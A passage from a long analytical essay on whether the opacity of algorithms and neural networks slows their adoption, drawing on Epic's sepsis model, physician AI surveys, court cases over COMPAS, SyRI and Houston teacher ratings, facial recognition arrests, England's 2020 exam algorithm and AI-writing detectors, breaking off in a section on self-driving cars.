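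Outside validation of Epic's sepsis model began after the University of Michigan's health system asked Karandeep Singh to chair a committee overseeing machine learning, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh grew curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked or performed. Michigan had a licence for Epic's program, so he and his colleagues did not need the formula to compare its scores with what happened to the patients.

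They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. With the alert set to go off at a score of 6, the program would have flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis:

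Cases caught: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843, or 33% of all cases

Chance that an alert was right: 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even this ratio overstates the benefit, because most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the program flagged received antibiotics in good time. Only 183 did not, which is one for every 38 alerts.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores recorded after the intervention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters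 to patients. Wong and colleagues add that the model used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already ordered them, which gives that doctor no new information. The asthma rule arose in a similar way, because that model also learned from what doctors did. Anyone who knew the inputs and the definition of onset could have suspected the problem before running a test, which is a good argument for documentation.

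Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. This is a reasonable criticism of the test, but it also means that a hospital buying the product had to find out for itself whether it worked.

Later studies mostly supported the Michigan team. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the tool's AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 using only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

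Epic released a new version in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that development had begun in February 2021, before the Michigan paper came out, so the criticism can't have been the only cause. Documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use and was moving to a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. The new model combines many decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the formula it replaced, even for someone with full access.

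The new version is also more accurate. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new model on its own patients. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. When the alert was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Staff still had a heavy burden, because they had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop in the next 12 hours.

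The four health systems needed very different score thresholds. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia caught the same share with a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and a committee could not have foreseen this by reading the model. The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, which doctors can allow for if they know about it. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before the count was available.

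None of this shows that patients did better, and Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure that. There is some encouraging evidence for another Epic model, which predicts when patients will deteriorate. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study in which automatic calls to a hospital's emergency team were associated with fewer inpatient deaths, though other changes in care could explain the association.

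Hospitals kept using the old model despite its poor results. Michigan used it to alert staff until switching to the new version in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their findings. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, and that more than 100 organisations still used the original. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the original sent so many alerts that some doctors ignored them and some hospitals turned them off. Their complaint was about false alarms, which publishing the formula would not have reduced.

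### What hospitals and doctors adopted quickly

Predictive tools like Epic's alert are common. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, published in October 2026. Generative AI, which writes text, has since overtaken it. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. A market-research survey of executives at 120 health systems found that 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). The surveys asked different organisations about different products,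 so their figures can't be compared directly, but all of them show growth.

The best recent source on individual doctors is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of these, 72% named at least one use of AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The 2026 list of possible uses was slightly longer, which may account for a little of the increase. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

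| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

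Most of the fastest-growing uses involve language models, which doctors use through chatbots, search products and note-writing tools. Language models are among the largest and least interpretable neural networks. A note-writing tool, often called an AI scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the record. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* follows a provider where the share of outpatient consultations using a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in 16 months. At one large American health system, according to *Beyond human ears*, more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million patient encounters in 14 months. British family doctors have been slower to adopt them. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey from August 2025, 14% used a scribe, 39% intended to and 46% had no plans to.

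Doctors have adopted scribes despite their errors. Of the British users, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or even critical implications, yet 80% said the tools saved them time on documentation. Doctors may tolerate the errors partly because a doctor who was in the room can correct the draft without knowing how the network produced it. An interviewee in Yu and Talwalkar's study said that users can likewise tell when a spreadsheet formula written by AI is wrong, because it doesn't work. The interviewees also spoke more warmly of chatbots than of tools that give a single recommendation, because doctors are used to questioning colleagues and can ask a chatbot a follow-up question. The chatbot's reply may not describe the actual calculation, but it may contain a claim that the doctor can look up.

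Software that reads scans is harder to check in this way, since a doctor who could easily confirm every result would have less need of it. The US Food and Drug Administration has still cleared hundreds of AI imaging products without requiring that anyone be able to interpret their networks. The share of physicians who use AI for diagnosis, 17%, is a poor measure of how doctors have received these products, because it covers other diagnostic tools too and most physicians do not read scans for a living.

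Many hospitals do not carefully test the tools they buy, even when they cannot see how those tools work. eMarketer's *Most US hospitals aren't testing their predictive AI models for bias* reports, from a survey of 2,425 hospitals in 2023, that 61% of those with predictive models tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. Testing was more common in 2024, when 71% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them, even though hospitals that buy models know less about them. Testing requires data and skilled staff, which hospitals that build models already have.

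Everson and colleagues found a similar pattern with generative AI. Hospitals that tested their predictive models thoroughly were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already. These hospitals seem to have delayed adoption out of caution, but remained open to the technology.

### Opacity among the other barriers

Yu and Talwalkar sort the reasons for using or avoiding AI into four groups: the decision-maker's background, their view of the model, the consequences for them, and those for other people. Opacity belongs to the second group, along with invented facts and poor performance. Seven of the 16 interviewees complained that AI decisions were more opaque than human ones, but only two of them came from medicine. Others talked about legal liability, reputation, confidence in their own expertise, extra work and tools that did not fit their routine.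 They were much more comfortable with administrative uses, where a mistake does little harm.

Sixteen interviews can show which reasons exist but not how common or powerful each one is. The researchers found people through their own contacts, published articles about AI and recommendations, so the interviewees were probably more interested in AI than most doctors. Some of the findings also went out of date quickly. The medical interviewees said that clinicians rarely used AI to search patients' histories. By early 2026, 28% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey used it to summarise charts, although the networks had still not become interpretable.

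Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, instead identifies lack of training as the barrier in Brazil. Gomes gave staff in two government offices in the Federal District a 20-hour course on using free chatbots and protecting data. Average processing time fell by 18.2% in the first office, from about 18 days to under 15, and by 50% in the second, where staff had to review every AI draft before issuing it.

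This is weak evidence about hospitals. The first office belonged to the health department but handled disciplinary cases, not patients, and the second belonged to the economic development department. Gomes compared each office only with its own past, not with an untrained office, so new managers or an easier caseload could explain part of the improvement. Gomes also invented the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the official report on one of them, all of which the paper discloses. The two examples do show that staff can take up opaque tools without anyone explaining the networks to them.

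In the American Medical Association's survey, 92% of physicians were also interested in more training. But 27% had received none, and use was growing fast anyway, so lack of training can't be the main barrier to adoption for doctors in general.

The same survey asked physicians what would help them adopt AI. Nearly nine in ten rated it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and monitor it over time, and almost as many wanted assurances about data privacy. Other top requirements were a way to report problems, cover under ordinary malpractice insurance and a good fit with the record system. When physicians ranked seven possible regulations, clear rules on liability came first, monitoring of products already in use came second, and new duties to tell patients about AI came last. Physicians therefore wanted some forms of transparency, mainly published test results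 and outcome data. Disclosing the use of AI was a low priority, though patients might have ranked the options differently.

Hospitals also buy for practical reasons. In 2024, 90% of hospitals that used the leading vendor's record software had predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals that used other vendors' software. Among hospitals in larger groups, 86% used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Transparency is unlikely to explain these differences. A hospital can switch on a model that comes with its record system without installing anything new, and a large group can spread the cost and employ staff to look after it.

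### Whether hospitals wait for transparency

In health care, the strict factual version of the claim is false. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis alert, whose formula was secret, and many kept it after researchers had shown that it performed badly. Most American physicians in the 2026 survey use AI, and much of what they use is language models that nobody can fully interpret. Epic did give customers an information sheet with accuracy figures, which a defender of the claim could count as transparency in the broad sense. But if a vendor's own information sheet is enough to meet the precondition, it hardly constrains anyone.

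The weaker claim, that opacity slows adoption, is more plausible. Doctors say they trust tools more when they understand them, and liability gives them a real reason to want that understanding. The effect is probably strongest where a doctor must answer for a result and cannot independently check it, as with a diagnosis from a scan. It is probably weak for a draft letter. The survey figures fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if doctors were just more careful when the stakes are higher. Only a comparison of equally accurate tools could distinguish these explanations.

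The sepsis alert also shows why a hospital's decision to buy a tool should be considered separately from its doctors' decision to use it. Managers bought the alert without seeing how it worked, and doctors later ignored it because it was usually wrong. Better documentation and local testing could have warned the managers, but doctors would still have faced about seven false alarms for every real case even if each alert had come with an explanation.

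## Policing and schools: when people must be able to challenge the result

A doctor can ignore an alert and a patient can usually refuse a treatment, but someone under arrest or a pupil whose exam board has lowered a grade cannot refuse the decision. When a public body uses its power against a person, courts generally expect it to give reasons that the person can test. A score that nobody outside the vendor can check may fail this requirement even if it is accurate.

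### The right to check the evidence

The American version of this rule predates AI. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1982, two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could cross-examine its director, but the court held that this was not enough and overturned the dismissals, without finding that the laboratory had made a mistake.

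The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied this precedent to software that rated teachers. The constitutional principle of due process bars the state from taking away a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. A public employee with a protected job must therefore be told the cause of a dismissal in enough detail to be able to show any error. Courts adjust the requirements to the situation, considering among other things how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would help.

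European courts can reach a similar result through the right to private life. A government that interferes with that right must show that the interference is proportionate, which is difficult if it won't reveal how its system selects people.

A person facing a software score may be able to contest it without being able to read the model. Likewise, the air traffic controllers needed a sample and a laboratory of their own to challenge a drug test, but they did not need to understand its chemistry. Some writers nevertheless expected transparency rules to keep deep learning out of public decisions altogether. Shortly before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, the trade magazine Electronic Design reported the entrepreneur Rand Hindi's warning that a transparency requirement could effectively prohibit the technology.

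### Secret risk scores

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in confinement.

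Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the vendor, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. The justices reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answer. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

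The ruling came with conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the vendor has kept the weights secret;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies question whether it rates minority offenders as high risk too often;
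- the tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his score, but not the formula. He could confirm the report's figure of 12 previous arrests, but he couldn't find out how much it had raised his score or argue that it should have counted for less. The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who learns that the weights are secret still doesn't know how far to discount the result. Validation could have helped, but the studies the court reviewed reached different conclusions. A New York study found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a later Californian study found that the general scale met the usual standard and the violence scale did not.

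The developer of COMPAS said he had not designed it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). A law review article, *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

The case is evidence against the factual version of the claim, because a state's highest court knowingly allowed judges to use a secret score. The court's compromise is awkward, though, because if a score affects the sentence, the defendant has a strong reason to test it, and if it doesn't, the judge doesn't need it. The court answered that a score may support a conclusion that the judge could have reached on other grounds.

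The Dutch government had less success defending SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked files from different public bodies, using up to 17 categories of personal data. A risk model gave points for suspicious combinations, such as two people who claimed benefits at separate addresses but seemed to live together. If the total passed a threshold, an analyst reviewed the case and could issue a risk report, which the authorities could keep for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

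The government would not disclose the model because people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said SyRI used a simple decision tree, while the campaigners who sued believed it used deep learning. The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not verify the government's description. It accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law did not rule it out.

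The court struck down the SyRI rules as a violation of the right to private life. People could not defend themselves against a report they could not check and might not know about. No one could check whether the model treated poor people or immigrants unfairly, which mattered because the government had used it only in what it called problem districts. The court also objected to the amount of data and the lack of an independent review before each project.

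The campaigners had also argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing. The court did not accept that this made the system unnecessary, so the government lost without anyone showing that the model was inaccurate. But the judges did not order the government to publish the model, and they suggested that other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy. Loomis's case differed partly in degree. He had seen his score and the answers behind it, whereas a person in SyRI's files might never have learned that a report existed.

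### Los Angeles and Chicago

Some police forces gave up scoring systems without a court ordering them to. Los Angeles had two. PredPol marked small areas of the map where it predicted crime, and LASER included a points system for listing people as "chronic offenders". Activists fought for years to obtain records about both.

In March 2019 the police department's inspector general reported that officers had selected people for the list inconsistently, and that many of those on it had little or no record of violent crime. The department ended the programme soon afterwards. The inspector general had also been unable to establish whether PredPol reduced crime. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, when the police chief, Michel Moore, blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget. PredPol's founders had published its basic mathematics in academic journals, so secrecy about the algorithm can't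 have been the whole problem.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. The police did not release the full formula. In 2016, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, evaluated an early version and found that the people on it were no less likely to be shot than a comparison group, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later, Chicago's inspector general criticised them as unreliable, partly because they counted arrests that never led to a conviction, and said the police had trained officers poorly.

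Both cities officially ended their programs because of poor results and poor management, and in PredPol's case also because of cost. Opacity probably mattered indirectly. Residents could not easily find out who was on a list or why, so the faults were discovered only when an inspector or a research team gained access. Chicago might have ended its list sooner if outsiders could have examined it from the start, but publishing the full formula would not have made the list more useful to the police if the results had stayed the same.

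### Facial recognition

The main use of deep learning in policing is facial recognition. A network converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, and engineers train it so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. Software can then compare lists a and b by calculating:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum found by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two identical lists have a similarity of 1. The individual numbers do not stand for features such as the width of the nose, so the software can't show an officer which features made two faces match.

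In a typical investigation, an officer submits a picture from a security camera and the software returns the most similar faces in a database. Even very accurate software can produce false matches. If it wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 10 million photographs would return about ten strangers. If the culprit's photograph were not in the database, every match would be wrong. An officer who compares the pictures by eye adds little protection, because the software has already selected people who look alike.

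CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, software wrongly identified the Florida man, Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, as the person who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of the state. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank frauds in North Dakota.

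ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case tested whether a face recognition match alone can justify an arrest. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued the detective, and the judge refused the detective immunity at this stage, so the case can go on.

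According to Osorio's complaint, the department's own policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads. A Kentucky League of Cities (2025) policy likewise states that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the evidence police need for an arrest. If the complaint is right, the detective had been told about the software's limits but relied on it too heavily. An explanation of the match might not have helped, but checking where Osorio had been that day would have. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes another wrongful-arrest suit, in Nevada, where training is also at issue.

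Evidence that seems to confirm a facial recognition match can depend on the match itself. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial recognition had produced her name, and the victim then picked her photograph out of a set. A victim may easily make this mistake when the software has chosen the photograph for its resemblance to the attacker. A judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer because her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

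Detroit had changed its rules by then. In 2024 it settled with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested in 2020 for stealing watches. The settlement lets Detroit keep using facial recognition software, but bars police from arresting anyone based on a match alone, and from showing a witness the matched person's photograph unless other evidence points to that person. It also required training for officers and a review of earlier cases in which a match had led to an arrest warrant.

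Defendants also need to know that police used the software at all, and so do judges, who otherwise can't ask how reliable it is. In Cleveland, officers obtained a search warrant in a murder investigation after a match from Clearview AI, a company that searches a huge collection of photographs from the internet. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* describes claims that officers did not tell the judge who issued the warrant about the software, although Clearview warns users to treat results only as leads. The ACLU of Ohio reports that the trial judge excluded the evidence from the search and that prosecutors appealed.

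A New Jersey appeals court went further in 2023, in the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom police had identified as a robbery suspect with the help of a facial recognition search. It ruled that he was entitled to information about the search, including which software the police had used, its error rates, any changes they had made to the photograph and the other candidates the search had returned. A defence expert can use a high error rate or a heavily edited photograph to challenge the match, and might find that another candidate lives near the crime scene. Police can supply the documentation and the records of the search without anyone understanding the network.

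Britain's most important ruling also concerned testing. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of it was unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to look for. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had withheld details for commercial reasons, but the court held that the force still had its own legal duty to investigate. South Wales Police revised its policies and later resumed using the technology.

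These rulings have restricted police use without stopping its growth. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts among more than 3 million faces scanned. These data are useful, but the false-alert figure does not include wanted people the cameras missed. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, reports that the force began a trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' phones in November 2026, and that Merseyside Police planned to use live cameras in Liverpool with government money. Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) reports growing use in Cleveland, despite the dispute over the warrant.

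*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to be more sceptical of AI in security and surveillance than in medical diagnosis. But police forces, not the people whom the cameras scan, choose the software. A force can benefit from a correct match without being able to explain it, provided that officers find other evidence before they make an arrest.

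### Rating teachers in Houston

Houston's teachers had a stronger legal case than Loomis, because their scores came close to deciding whether they kept their jobs. From 2011 the school district rated many of them with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the average progress across Texas. The software then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

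index = growth score ÷ standard error

A teacher whose pupils fell 4 points short, with a standard error of 2, would have an index of −2. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. The teachers' expert pointed out that scores of −1.99 and −2.01 did not differ meaningfully, but they received different labels.

The labels could affect whether teachers kept their jobs. For several years pupil performance made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal, and in 2012 the district adopted a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It kept about 75% to 80% of them in each of three school years, but it did send some teachers letters that gave low value-added scores as a reason for dismissal.

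Education Week (2017) noted that SAS kept the program secret from the district as well as the teachers. The district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake once someone found it. It told teachers that changing one score would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. The judge concluded from this that no teacher could verify any score without the data behind all of them.

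In May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that secret scores denied teachers due process. The court followed the drug-test case and held that teachers must be able to test the accuracy of their own scores. But SAS did not have to reveal its program. The district could respect the company's trade secrets by not using the scores for dismissals.

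The judge threw out the teachers' other claims, including one that the model was too biased and unstable to be a rational measure of teaching. The law allows governments to use blunt tools, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with effectiveness, defined as a teacher's effect on test results. The teachers therefore won only on whether they could check EVAAS, not on whether it was good enough. The Hague court divided the issues in much the same way three years later.

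The ruling came before trial and was not a final verdict, and the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the union's announcement, reposted by the education historian Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers added that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. In this case, a lack of transparency did stop the district from using the scores for dismissals, but only after it had relied on the system for years.

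### Published methods in England and Wisconsin

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, published the method that it used to award grades in 2020, when the pandemic had cancelled exams. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject from best to worst. For larger classes, the algorithm ignored the teachers' grades and worked out how many of each grade the school should receive. The core of the formula was:

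P = C + r × (q − p)

P is the share of pupils at a school who would get a particular grade in a subject, and C is the share who got it in recent years. The bracket adjusts for differences between year groups: q is the share that pupils' earlier exam results predicted for 2020, and p is the share the same method would have predicted for the previous year groups. The term r is the share of pupils whose earlier results were available.

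Suppose 20% of a school's recent pupils got an A in history. Based on earlier results, the predicted share of As is 26% for this year's group and 22% for the previous groups. If r is 1, the new share is 20 + (26 − 22) = 24%, so a class of 25 gets six As. The top six pupils in the teacher's ranking get them, and the seventh gets a lower grade, however good that pupil's work was. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a top grade for the same reason. Where five or fewer pupils took a subject, the algorithm kept the teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. This helped private schools because they had more small classes.

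Ofqual released a technical report of more than 300 pages on the day pupils received their A-level results. Almost 40% of the algorithm's grades were lower than those teachers had submitted, and pupils could not appeal against their place in the ranking. Four days later, the government abandoned the algorithm's results and let pupils have their teachers' grades if these were higher.

Documentation of the grading method helped journalists and statisticians explain within days what was wrong with it, but gave individual pupils no basis for an appeal. The teachers' judgements that replaced the method were less transparent, since they had no published formula. Pupils preferred the teachers' grades partly because they were higher, but many also objected that the original method let other pupils' past results limit their own.

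Wisconsin's dropout warning system has lasted much longer. Since the early 2010s the state has used machine learning to estimate which younger pupils are unlikely to finish high school on time, so that schools can help them. Jared Knowles, who built the system, published an account of the method in 2015. In 2023 the news site The Markup reported that, by the state's own finding, the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. False alarms were also much more common for Black pupils than for white ones.

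A false alarm that leads to extra tutoring may do little harm, though it could also lower a teacher's expectations. The more important question is whether the warnings help. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied the system in 2023 and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk, but could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They also found that schools could direct help about as well by using information about a pupil's school and district, without individual predictions. Publishing the method had not shown whether the warnings helped, because that required data on what happened to the pupils.

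### How far these cases apply to deep learning

COMPAS, the Houston ratings and the exam algorithm did not use deep learning. Wisconsin's warnings came from other kinds of machine learning, and the Dutch court accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning either. These cases therefore don't show that institutions reject neural networks because nobody can understand them. Northpointe and SAS could have ended most of the opacity by releasing their formulas and data, and Ofqual did release its formula.

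The legal reasoning could still apply to a neural network, because a teacher can't check a score whether the vendor hides the formula or the formula is too complex to follow. On this view, deep learning makes the problem worse, because publishing the formula alone would not solve it.

A neural network could, however, meet the standard of accuracy in the Houston opinion. The judge defined accuracy narrowly, as whether the software had calculated a score correctly from the right data by the vendor's own method. If the vendor gave a teacher's expert the weights and the data, the expert could rerun the network and check whether it produced the same score, even though neither the expert nor the vendor could say what the weights meant. The judge treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question.

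This would satisfy the principle in the drug-test case, but it might not satisfy a teacher who wanted to know what had gone wrong in the classroom. Pupils and defendants would also find the right expensive to use, since they would need an expert to rerun a large model. The cases give good support for requiring that people can test the evidence against them, but much weaker support for requiring that the model be interpretable. In the facial recognition rulings, which do concern deep learning, courts have so far asked for error rates, checks for bias and other evidence.

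### AI detectors and chatbots

Detectors of AI-written work are the closest thing in schools to a facial recognition match. A common method uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model estimates the probability p of each word given the words before it, and the software combines these into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p )

N is the number of words. The perplexity would be 2 if the model gave every word a probability of one half, and 50 if it gave every word a probability of one in 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a low perplexity is a sign that a machine wrote the text. But some people also write predictably, especially in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-generated, but they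 were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Later detectors may do better, and many use networks trained directly on human and machine writing.

A pupil accused of using AI to write an essay has little evidence to check. Plagiarism software shows the source next to the pupil's text so that a teacher can compare them, but an AI-writing detector usually gives a percentage, and there is no original to find. The pupil can offer drafts and notes or explain the essay aloud, much as Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank. However, a pupil who kept no drafts may have no such evidence.

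Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector, a deep learning product, in August 2023, partly because of its opacity and the risk of error. The university said the company gave no detailed account of how the software reached its results. It also calculated that if 1% of human work triggered a false alarm, roughly the rate Turnitin had claimed, the 75,000 papers it had submitted in 2022 could have produced 750 false accusations. Many other schools used detectors. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used them in the 2024–25 school year.

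Chatbots spread faster, often before schools had decided whether to allow them. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, citing concerns about learning and accuracy, and reversed the policy four months later. The Center for Democracy and Technology found that 85% of teachers and 86% of students had used AI in 2024–25, for school or personal purposes. In RAND's 2025 surveys, which covered only schoolwork, 54% of students and 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI. Both figures had risen by more than 15 percentage points within a year or two, and training and school policies had not kept up.

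A teacher can check a chatbot's lesson plan without understanding the network, just as a doctor can check an AI scribe's draft, and no pupil needs to appeal against the plan. If the same teacher accepts a chatbot's mark for an essay, the pupil may need to contest that mark, and the chatbot, when asked for its reasons, may give only a plausible justification. A second teacher can properly check the mark by reading the essay, although this uses some of the time the software saved.

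## Self-driving cars: outcome data and permission to operate

Nobody can review a driverless car's decision to brake before the car brakes, whereas a second teacher can reread an essay before the mark counts. Passengers seldom want to review such decisions, because they mainly want to arrive unhurt. They are no more likely to ask why a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver) changed lanes than to ask a bus driver the same question. Regulators do need information, because they decide whether the cars may use public roads and can later withdraw that permission.

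Outcome data are well suited to deciding whether self-driving cars may operate on public roads, because a large fleet drives millions of miles and a crash is easier to recognise than a missed diagnosis. With enough miles, a regulator can compare the fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers without understanding the software. Explanations matter more after a particular crash, when engineers have to find the fault and a court may have to decide who pays.

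### From modules to a single network

Early driverless cars used a chain of separate programs, or modules. One labelled the objects around the car, another predicted where each would go, a third planned a path and a fourth worked the steering and brakes. The labelling module was usually a deep network, but engineers could record what each module passed to the next. If the car hit a cyclist, they could tell from the log whether the software had failed to detect the cyclist, predicted that the cyclist would turn off, or planned a bad path.

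An end-to-end network does the whole job at once, from camera images to driving commands. In 2016 researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained one on video of people driving, paired with what each driver did with the wheel. Training adjusted the weights to make this figure as small as possible:

error = (1/N) × Σ (s − ŝ)²

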